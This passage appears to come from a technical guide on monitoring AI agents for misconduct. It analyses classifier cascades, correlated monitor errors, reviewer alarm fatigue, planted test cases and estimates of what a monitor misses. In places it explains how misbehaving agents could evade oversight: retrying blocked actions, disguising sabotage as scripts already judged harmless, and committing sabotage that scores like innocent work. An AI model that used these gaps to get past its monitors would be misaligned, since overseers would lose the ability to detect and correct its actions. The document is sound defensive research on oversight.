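The next table shows the precision these figures imply at assumed base rates of 0.1% and 1% per action, using the miss rates for overeager actions.

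| Base rate | Stage | Real alarms per million actions | False alarms per million actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | After stage one | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | After both stages | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1% | After stage one | 9,340 | 84,150 | 10% |
| 1% | After both stages | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms but also removes 104 real ones. With the miss rates for data theft, the final precision would be slightly higher, at 19% and 70%.

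The 1% rows probably describe a riskier setting than Anthropic's own. The post calls the 10,000 actions real traffic and doesn't mention removing dangerous ones. If none were removed, some of the blocks counted as false positives were correct, and the base rate can't have been much above 0.5%. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier would have correctly blocked 0.8% of the traffic, but it blocked only 0.4% in total.

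Dividing the published rates gives the second stage's own error rates. It receives 8.5% of all innocent actions and blocks 0.4% of the total, so it flags 0.4/8.5, or 4.7%, of those it receives. It receives 93.4% of all overeager actions and blocks 83% of the total, so its recall on those it receives is 83/93.4, or 89%, and it misses 11%. For data theft, it misses 4.0%. By coincidence, its performance on the actions it receives is nearly the same as that of the monitor in the running example. Its likelihood ratio for overeager actions is 19, compared with 11 for the first stage.

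The 17% miss rate is the least certain of these numbers. It comes from 9 misses in 52 actions, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Across that interval, precision at a base rate of 0.1% only varies between 15% and 19%, but the number of misses per thousand dangerous actions could be anywhere from about 90 to 300.

The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Verdicts do change between runs. When Yang and colleagues ran a newer version of the classifier three times on the same 24 unauthorized actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

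### Errors that both stages share

A builder who has tested two monitors separately may be tempted to multiply their error rates. This is right only if the monitors make their mistakes independently. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the general formulas. In the notation used here, with both monitors' rates measured on all cases,

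combined recall = r₁·r₂ + c₁

combined false positive rate = f₁·f₂ + c₀

where c₁ is the covariance between the two verdicts on misconduct and c₀ the covariance on innocent cases. Both are zero if the monitors are independent. If they tend to flag the same cases, both are positive, so the cascade catches more misconduct than multiplication predicts but also raises more false alarms.

Auto mode's two stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so they probably share many mistakes. The second stage would flag at least 0.4% of innocent actions if it ran on all of them, because it flags that many in the cascade. If it would flag 0.5%, multiplying that by the first stage's 8.5% would give a combined false positive rate of 0.04%, a tenth of the real rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the predicted precision would then be 66% instead of 17%. Anthropic avoided this error by measuring the false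 positive rate of the whole pipeline.

Even a slight correlation between the monitors' errors makes a cascade much less effective. The table shows two monitors, each with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on all traffic, at a base rate of 0.1%.

| Correlation between errors | Recall | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 2,498 | 24% |
| 0.07 | 82% | 5,819 | 12% |
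| 0.56 | 86% | 29,071 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 49,950 | 1.8% |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which language models picked the better of two responses. Errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. Nobody knows whether these figures would be similar for misconduct, but if so, checking one leading model's alarms with another would help very little.

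Noumi and colleagues recommend that the second stage use a different provider's model, a different kind of evidence or a rule-based check. The evidence for changing providers is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models in general. In Hossain and colleagues' larger comparison of leading models, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 among Google's own models.

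Changing the prompt or asking for reasoning may not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. Independent judges would be expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once. By Kohli's measure, the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges, and different prompts or step-by-step reasoning changed this little.

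Using a different kind of evidence at each stage looks more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. But they measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same inputs.

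Medical tests share false positives too. For *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* (2017), Kosack, Shanks and colleagues ran eight rapid HIV tests on blood samples from six African clinics. One test, Determine, was wrongly positive on 8% of the samples without HIV. Another, Vikia, was wrongly positive on 61 samples, and Determine was also wrong on 46 of those, when chance alone would have produced about five. Part of the reason may be that manufacturers sometimes build different tests from the same ingredients. The researchers concluded that only raw results from local samples can show which tests to combine. The equivalent for a monitor is to run both stages on the same innocent traffic and count the false alarms they share.

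### What the first stage clears

A stage that can only confirm or cancel earlier alarms can lower recall but can't raise it, because it never receives the cases that earlier stages missed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) warns that a first test with poor recall makes the whole sequence perform poorly, however good the second test is. In auto mode, the first stage misses 6.6% of overeager actions, so even a perfect second stage would leave the miss rate at 6.6%.

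For this reason, the first stage needs a low threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted the extra false alarms. To lose fewer of those attacks at the second stage, their final system uses a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's logits, so strong evidence from the probe can outweigh a weakly negative score from the classifier.

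Rules that run before the classifier are also a stage. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, 51 of the 142 unauthorized actions never reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the total. The actual classifier missed 70.3% of the actions that did reach it, so fixing either problem alone would have left many misses.

Fixing some misses requires better information rather than another stage. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had authorized the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) isn't permission to overwrite the project's history. Another stage given the same words could easily make the same mistake. When Anthropic later gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell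 from 12% to 7%.

### What an alarm costs

Whether 17% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each alarm in auto mode, a million actions at a base rate of 0.1% would require about 400 hours. Instead, auto mode blocks the action and prompts the agent to find a safer way. According to Anthropic, a false positive then results in "a single retry".

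Suppose a missed action does $1,000 of damage, a human review costs $5 and a retry costs 5 cents. Under the cost rule for thresholds, calling a person is worthwhile when the chance of misconduct is above about 0.5%, but blocking the action and retrying is worthwhile above 0.005%. Refusing a customer's request outright does more harm than a retry, because the customer may have no other way to get the answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's weapons safeguard refused 0.38% of traffic, and that this and its computing cost limited its use.

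After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. An innocent agent would reach 20 blocks after an average of about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, or about 5,000 with both stages. In practice, false blocks probably cluster, because an agent blocked during an innocent task is likely to try something similar next.

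Retries also give a misbehaving agent more chances to get past the classifier. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that keeps trying has a 43% chance of getting a dangerous action through before three blocks in a row stop it. The true chance may be lower, because a classifier that catches one attempt will often catch the next, or higher, if the agent learns from each block. The miss rate per action therefore doesn't measure how well the system stops a persistent agent.

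The operator also has to decide what happens when a stage gives no verdict. Claude Code blocks the action. When Yang and colleagues replaced its checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused to answer all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treated each refusal as a block. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134. Noumi and colleagues recommend recording such cases as a separate outcome, so that a failure of the monitor isn't recorded as a judgment about the agent.

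## Keeping human reviewers effective when most alarms are false

An automatic block can deal with many alarms, but someone usually has to read the transcript before a company suspends a customer or concludes that a model is scheming. The reviewer is then the last stage of the cascade and can miss misconduct like any other stage. If r is the monitor's recall and h is the share of real alarms that reviewers recognize, then

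overall detection = r · h

If h were fixed, lowering the threshold could only increase the number of bad transcripts caught. But h may fall as precision falls, and then lowering the threshold can reduce that number.

In the normal model of the running example, the monitor flags 900 bad transcripts a day at the builder's threshold, with a precision of 1.8%. At a stricter threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate, it flags 435, with a precision of 30%. Suppose reviewers recognize 95% of the real alarms at the stricter threshold but only 40% at the builder's, where nearly everything they read is innocent. They catch 413 bad transcripts a day at the stricter threshold and 360 at the builder's. Reviewers catch fewer at the builder's threshold whenever their recognition rate there is less than about 48% of their rate at the stricter one.

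The 40% is invented, and whether recognition falls that far depends on how people behave. But some of the loss would occur even if recognition didn't fall at all. Reviewers who pick 500 alarms a day at random will see about 9 real ones at the sensitive setting and about 150 at the stricter one. Reviewers who start with the highest scores avoid this loss, because they read the same 500 transcripts at either setting.

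### The cry-wolf effect

People trust an alarm less after many false ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in *Cry Wolf* (1984) by threatening participants with an electric shock, cancelling it, and then threatening them again. Their fear response was weaker the second time.

*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people respond more slowly when few warnings are real. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was real, so they would answer about a quarter of all alarms if a quarter were real. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

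If every alarm looks the same, either all are worth answering or none are, so the minority who answered all or none had the more logical strategy. Matching the response rate to precision (the share of alarms that are real) would be disastrous for a monitor of rare misconduct, because reviewers would ignore most real alarms. The table shows how many real alarms they would answer if they matched in this way and chose alarms at random.

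| False positive rate | Real alarms per day | Precision | Real alarms answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 1.8% | 16 |
| 1% | 726 | 6.8% | 49 |
| 0.1% | 435 | 30% | 132 |
| 0.01% | 214 | 68% | 146 |

With these reviewers, the most sensitive setting catches the least misbehavior. This is close to a worst case, because someone whose whole job is to read alarms has less reason to skip them than an engineer busy with other work, and reviewers can find clues in the transcript about which alarms deserve attention.

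Designers often cause false alarms by setting thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the "fail-safe approach". The false alarms reduce operators' trust, and operators then respond late or not at all.

False alarms may also do more damage than other kinds of unreliability. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a driving experiment in which the errors were in timing. An early warning sound helped people find hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, warnings that were 80% reliable gave no meaningful benefit. However, hazards were more common in one experiment than in the other, which may explain part of the difference.

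### The low-prevalence effect

Reviewers can also overlook misconduct in the transcripts they check because they so rarely find any. The best evidence comes from visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in images that resembled baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people searching for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

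| Displays with a tool | Misses, no correction | False alarms, no correction | Misses, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Without corrections, misses tripled as tools became rare, but false alarms fell to less than a tenth of their earlier rate. In the normal model, the separation d between the two classes is about 3.7 in all three rows. The participants seem to have been equally good at telling tools from other objects throughout, but they needed more evidence to report a tool when tools were rare. Psychologists call this a shift in criterion, which amounts to raising the threshold.

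Under the cost rule, such a shift makes sense for someone who considers both kinds of error equally bad. But an operator who accepts 50 false alarms for each real one has presumably decided that a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Reviewers who raise their own thresholds without saying so partly undo that decision.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations between medium prevalence (around 50%) and low prevalence. The ability to tell targets from distractors (sensitivity) changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which is consistent with no change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than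 half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. But the bias would have to be very large to account for the whole shift.

Radiologists show this effect in their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal screening, more than double their miss rate in the later session. Such a session also differs from a working day in other ways, and an earlier laboratory study that Fleck and Mitroff cite found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy.

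The prevalence a reviewer faces is the monitor's precision. Suppose transcript reviewers performed like Fleck and Mitroff's participants who couldn't correct their answers. At the builder's threshold, precision is close to 2%, so reviewers would recognize 69% of the 900 real alarms, or 621. The two-monitor cascade described earlier raises only 810 real alarms, but its precision is 24%, so reviewers would recognize between 81% and 90% of them, or 656 to 729. They would therefore catch more misconduct with the cascade despite its lower recall, while reading about 3,300 alarms a day instead of 50,850.

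Raising the threshold to a 0.1% false positive rate, by contrast, leaves 435 real alarms, so reviewers would catch at most about 390. At the sizes measured in this experiment, the low-prevalence effect is therefore too weak to justify giving up half of the monitor's recall. Only something closer to the cry-wolf effect could justify that.

Rarity may have a larger effect when targets are extremely rare, but there is little research on such cases. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in Caruso and colleagues' analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of displays. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) examined much rarer targets in a game where players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely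 to Be Missed*.

Detection of each item depended on how often that item appeared. Reviewers may therefore still be poor at spotting sabotage in a queue where 30% of alarms are real, if almost all of the real alarms are reward hacking.

### Other explanations for the misses

Fleck and Mitroff thought their participants had seen the tools. Participants had apparently pressed "absent" out of habit and realized their mistake a moment later. When they were allowed to correct their answers, the miss rate was 10% whether tools appeared in 10% of displays or in 2%. The constant separation in their results can't show whether this explanation is right, because hasty "absent" answers would also raise misses and lower false alarms.

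This explanation holds up less well when the search is difficult. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite later work in which the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers or were asked to confirm them. Reading a long transcript resembles those harder searches, but approving a one-line command takes a second or two, and a slip of the finger is quite plausible at that speed. An undo button is easy to add for both tasks.

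Boredom may also lead reviewers to miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays each, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. They measured mind wandering but did not control it, so something else could have caused both the wandering and the misses. A 10% target rate is also fairly high by the standards of a misbehavior monitor.

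The remedy depends on why reviewers miss misconduct. Those who require strong evidence before flagging a case need to expect more misconduct or be told to flag weaker evidence, while bored reviewers need breaks.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals and security centers

Alarm fatigue depends on both the number of alarms and the share that are false. A reviewer who gets ten alarms a day at 1.8% precision might come to distrust the monitor, but would hardly be worn out. Correct alarms can also add to fatigue if they need no response.

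Hospitals have measured false alarms most thoroughly. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in a month from 77 intensive-care beds (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day. Of the 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms that the researchers checked, 89% were false.

In a 2015 study, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so some of the delay may have come from nurses being busier at those times. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and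 June 2012, of which 80 ended in death.

Analysts in security operations centers, who watch a company's networks for attacks, have similar complaints, but their false alarms have been counted less often. The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of these analysts, reflects practitioners' impressions. In many of the alarms the interviewees dismissed, the software had correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but the behavior had a legitimate explanation within the company. A monitor of AI agents will have the same problem if it has no information about what users have authorized.

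In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target raised alarms about intruders who went on to steal 40 million card numbers. Target's staff looked at the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. Nobody can show that earlier false alarms caused this decision, but analysts whose alarms are mostly false are likely to make this kind of mistake.

Users of coding agents also learn to turn off permission requests, which serve as their alarms. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off altogether.

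The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 0.1% of commands were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected exactly those would approve 99.9%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they read some requests. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the two rates aren't really comparable. To find out whether users notice dangerous commands, someone has to show them one that is known to be dangerous.

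### The study of 1,053 paid testers

In 2026, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work with Claude Code in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

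The testers also added little to the classifier, blocking just 6 of the 116 commands it allowed. Blocking every command that either rejected would therefore have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Blocking only those that both rejected, as when a human reviewer can overrule the classifier's alarms, would have stopped 137, or 13% of the total. Most of the classifier's recall would have been lost. Testers who saw only the alarms might have behaved quite differently, because they would have known that each command had already been flagged.

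The study has serious limits as evidence about reviewers. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they blocked safe commands, so readers can't tell whether the testers required strong evidence before blocking a command or couldn't recognize danger.

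The study's main limitation is that it didn't vary how rare dangerous commands were. Each tester saw only one, and no comparison group saw many. Some testers might have approved the command even if half of the others had been dangerous, so the study can't show how much of the 86% miss rate came from rarity. The fall from 17% to 5% also has several possible causes, including tiredness, habit and what testers had learned about the requests. It compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through quickly.

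Anthropic's data from real use also support this, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may give their agents riskier work.

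The result is strong enough to reject the common assumption that a person who clicks "approve" on every action provides a reliable check. It is much weaker evidence about a trained reviewer who spends five minutes on a flagged transcript.

### Planted test cases

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on those images, increased the detection of rare targets. In the design Chen and Howe describe, participants searched 1,000 baggage images with a 2% target rate, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 images with a 50% rate. Participants then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones,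 but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity hardly changed.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered single planted cases through the work instead, which was as effective as a burst. In one experiment with 81 participants, detection of the target used in most of the planted cases rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Planting cases without feedback also raised detection of that target, so the main benefit seems to come from making people expect more targets. Feedback still seems worth giving, since only participants who received it got better at detecting the less frequently planted target.

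The benefit was narrow. In another experiment, people looked for both a T and an O, but every planted case contained the same letter, and detection of the other letter didn't improve. An operator who plants only obvious reward hacks should therefore not expect reviewers to get better at finding sabotage.

Chen and Howe's own results are less encouraging. In a simulated breast-screening task, they compared having two people read each image with using the same amount of effort to have one person read it along with enough planted cases to raise the target rate from 4% to 44%. With planted cases, readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing gain in sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The operator of a misbehavior monitor may still want that shift if they consider misses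 far worse than false alarms.

Airports already use the method on a large scale. Their scanners insert fake weapons into images of real luggage and immediately alert the screener when a threat they detected was a test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, but the performance data are classified.

Planted cases raise the base rate that reviewers see, and the operator has to decide how many to add. Suppose reviewers read 500 alarms a day, of which about 9 are real, and again recognize real cases at the rates in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. Adding 46 planted cases would raise the share of misconduct in what they read to about 10%, and they would catch about 7.2 of the real cases a day instead of 6.1. If they spent the same time on 46 more alarms from the monitor, they would catch about 6.7, slightly fewer than with planted cases.

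Raising the share of real and planted cases in the queue to 50% takes 482 planted cases and almost doubles the reviewers' work. They would catch about 8 real cases a day, but they could catch about 12 by reading 482 more alarms instead. A modest number of planted cases may therefore be worth the reviewers' time, but a balanced queue probably isn't if real alarms are waiting.

The operator also has to leave planted cases out of any estimate of precision. In the 10% queue, 55 of the 546 transcripts contain misconduct, but only 9 of those 55 came from the traffic. If the operator measures recognition on planted cases and then stops planting them, h will probably fall below the measured value.

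Feedback on ordinary alarms can undermine all this. In Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis, the criterion shifted further when people received feedback after every trial, presumably because the feedback taught them how rare targets were. Reviewers need to learn from their mistakes, but telling them "correct, innocent" 98 times out of 100 may make them worse at noticing the other two.

### Fewer alarms and better labels

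Grouping duplicates is the simplest way to reduce the number of alarms. If a monitor flags the same odd-looking deployment script in 16,650 transcripts, a third of the running example's false alarms, a reviewer could judge the script once. That would shorten the queue by about a third but only raise precision from 1.8% to 2.6%, so it would save labor without doing much to restore reviewers' trust in the alarms. An agent could also escape review by disguising sabotage as a script already judged harmless, so reviewers should keep sampling from each group.

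*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) reported that one hospital unit cut audible alarms by 89%, largely by changing the default settings for heart-rate alarms. This reduction doesn't show that nurses detected more emergencies.

Corrected probabilities can help reviewers choose where to look. The earlier example divided the monitor's alarms into an upper band of 1,499 a day and a lower band of 49,351. With label shift and a base rate of 0.1%, a third of the upper alarms are real, compared with 0.8% of the lower ones. If reviewers responded to a share of each band's alarms equal to that band's precision, they would answer about 170 real alarms a day, instead of the 16 they would answer using the overall precision for both bands. Uncorrected scores would do harm, since reviewers would soon find that an alarm marked "95%" is almost always false.

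No experiment in this literature has tested such labels on people reviewing AI transcripts, and reviewers may ignore an alarm labeled 0.8%. The lower band contains 400 of the 900 real alarms, so the operator should assign some review time to it instead of leaving the choice to each reviewer. Telling people the base rate may also affect them differently from letting them experience it, a difference that *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes in earlier research on visual search.

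### Limits on workload

The evidence for limiting workload is indirect. None of the studies of testers, nurses or wandering attention randomly assigned people to shorter shifts and measured what they caught.

Limiting each reviewer to half a day reduces the total caught if no one takes over, because even a reviewer who recognizes less in the afternoon still catches something. The operator gains by splitting the same hours between two people, each of whom reviews for half a day and does other work for the rest. If reviewers declined as steeply as Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, this could raise the number of catches by about half without adding reviewing hours. But even the fresh testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands, so shorter shifts alone would not have made them a dependable check.

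## Measuring what the monitor misses

Reviewers can only judge the transcripts that reach them. In the running example, the monitor clears 949,150 transcripts a day, and 100 of those are bad. If nobody looks for these 100, they don't appear in any of the operator's statistics, and the same would be true if there were 1,000.

### Verification bias

An operator who labels only alarms will confirm 900 cases of misconduct a day and find no misses, so recall will appear to be 100%. Labeling a few cleared transcripts as well solves the problem only if the operator corrects for the small fraction sampled.

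Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors often order a biopsy because a cheaper test came back positive, so most patients whose true condition they know had tested positive on it. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983).

Suppose the operator labels a random 10% of the day's alarms and a random 1% of the cleared transcripts.

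| | Alarms | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 50,850 | 949,150 |
| Labeled | 5,085 | 9,491 |
| Bad transcripts found | 90 | 1 |
| Estimated bad transcripts in total | 900 | 100 |

The monitor caught 90 of the 91 bad transcripts that were labeled, an apparent recall of 99%. Its apparent false positive rate is 34%, because flagged transcripts are heavily overrepresented among the innocent ones that were labeled. To correct both figures, the operator scales the labeled counts up to the full set of transcripts, multiplying flagged ones by 10 and unflagged ones by 100. The 90 catches become 900 and the single miss becomes 100, so recall is 900/1,000, or 90%. The corrected false positive rate is 5%.

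In general, if a is the share of traffic that raises an alarm and m is the share of cleared transcripts that are bad,

recall = a × precision / (a × precision + (1 − a) × m)

The correction assumes that, among transcripts with the same verdict, the operator's choice of which to label has nothing to do with whether they are bad. It fails if the operator labels only the cleared transcripts that customers complained about, since those are more likely to be bad than the rest.

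It also can't make up for a lack of data. One miss in the sample is compatible with about 3 to 560 misses a day, and so with a recall between 62% and nearly 100%.

### Random checks of cleared traffic

A random 5% of the cleared traffic is about 47,500 transcripts a day, almost as many as the monitor flags. On average, five of them contain misconduct. If a perfect checker finds exactly five, the 95% interval for recall runs from 79% to 97%. A sample this size would be enough to expose a serious failure. If the monitor still raised 900 real alarms but caught only half of all misconduct, the sample would contain about 45 misses rather than five.

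Narrowing the interval for recall to roughly 88% to 92% takes much longer. The operator needs to find about 100 misses, which means checking about 950,000 cleared transcripts, or 20 days of the 5% sample.

Reviewing the daily sample by hand would take about 500 full-time reviewers at five minutes per transcript, so the checker will almost certainly be another language model. Suppose it recognizes 90% of the monitor's misses. The table shows what the operator would conclude by treating all the checker's verdicts as correct.

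| Checker's false positive rate | Real misses found | False ones | Apparent misses per day | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 4.5 | 4.7 | 185 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 47 | 1,039 | 46% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 475 | 9,580 | 9% |

Even a checker far better than the monitor, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would make the monitor's recall look like 46% when it is actually 90%. Only about 1 in 9,500 cleared transcripts contains misbehavior, so the checker's false positive rate must be below about 1 in 10,500 for at least half of the transcripts it flags to contain misbehavior.

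People should therefore confirm whatever the checker flags. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 52 transcripts a day, which take a little over four hours to review.

The checker's misses are harder to deal with. If it tends to miss the same things as the monitor, it might catch 90% of all misconduct but only 30% of what the monitor missed. It would then find 1.5 misses a day, and the monitor's recall would appear to be 97%. To measure how much the checker catches of what the monitor misses, the operator can add known misconduct that the monitor cleared to the sample and count how much of it the checker flags. If the checker flags 30% of it, the operator can estimate the monitor's total misses by dividing the number of confirmed misses by 0.3.

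A better checker will usually find more misses, which makes an unchanged monitor look worse. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, compared three OpenAI models' judgments of ChatGPT conversations with labels from human experts. F1 scores rose from o1 to o3 to GPT-5 because the more capable models recognized more of the real problems. An operator who upgrades the checker should run the old one alongside it for a while before concluding that the monitor has deteriorated.

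Even a good checker can't detect some misses at the time. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the wording could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained of losing everything. Auditing each transcript as soon as the agent finished would not have caught it.

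### Sampling just below the threshold

The operator can find more misses per label by sampling cleared transcripts that scored just below the alarm threshold. In the normal model of the running example, the threshold flags 5% of innocent transcripts. The band of scores between that threshold and one that would flag 10% contains 50,000 transcripts, 50 of them bad. The other 50 misses are scattered among 899,150 lower-scoring transcripts, so a transcript sampled from the band is about 18 times as likely to be a miss.

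To estimate the total, the operator has to weight each miss by the number of transcripts it represents. With 5,000 labels in each group, a miss in the band counts as 10 and a miss elsewhere as about 180. The table shows four ways to divide 10,000 labels, assuming the labels are correct.

| Labels in the band | Labels elsewhere | Misses found | Standard error of estimated misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
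| 527 (plain random sample) | 9,473 | 1.1 | 97 |
| 1,900 | 8,100 | 2.4 | 83 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.3 | 97 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 9.1 | 213 |

Splitting the labels evenly between the band and the low-scoring traffic finds five times as many misses as a plain random sample but estimates their total number no better. The best split for estimating the total reduces the standard error only from 97 to 83. Concentrating labels on the band is therefore a good way to collect examples of what the monitor misses, but most labels should still go to the low-scoring traffic when the goal is to count them.

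With an even split, reviewers will find no misses outside the band on about three days in four. On those days, weighting gives an estimate of about 50 misses a day, half the true number. By the rule of three, finding none in 5,000 reviews is consistent with up to 540 misses a day outside the band, so the operator should report that uncertainty with the estimate.

Sampling near the threshold is weakest against misconduct that the monitor doesn't recognize at all. Suppose agents begin committing 500 acts of sabotage a day that score like innocent work. The monitor flags 25 of them, another 25 fall in the band and 450 score lower. An operator who audited only the band would see daily misses there rise from 50 to 75, while total daily misses rose from 100 to 575.

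A signal unrelated to the monitor's score can help find cases the monitor misses. Sheahan had judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found these conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. The users had apparently not noticed some of the violations.

A user's annoyance is a much weaker signal of a violation than a score just below the threshold. If users became annoyed in a tenth of conversations, and violations were twice as common in those conversations, they would contain only about 18% of all violations. Some of that doubling may also come from judges who find fault more readily when a user is annoyed. A coding agent that works alone overnight has no user whose reactions can be checked. Complaints, reversed code changes and unexpected access to files might be used as signals instead, as long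 as the operator also samples transcripts with none of these signs.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

A monitor with several stages can miss misconduct at any of them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a multi-stage system that monitors the company's internal traffic for misaligned models and unauthorized actions by agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally human responders, who aim to intervene before an incident escalates.

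Any layer can drop a real case, so a test should follow each case through the whole system and count it as caught only if someone received it. Preferably, the test should also record how long that took, because recall as usually defined counts an alert as a success even if it reaches a responder after the agent has deleted the database.

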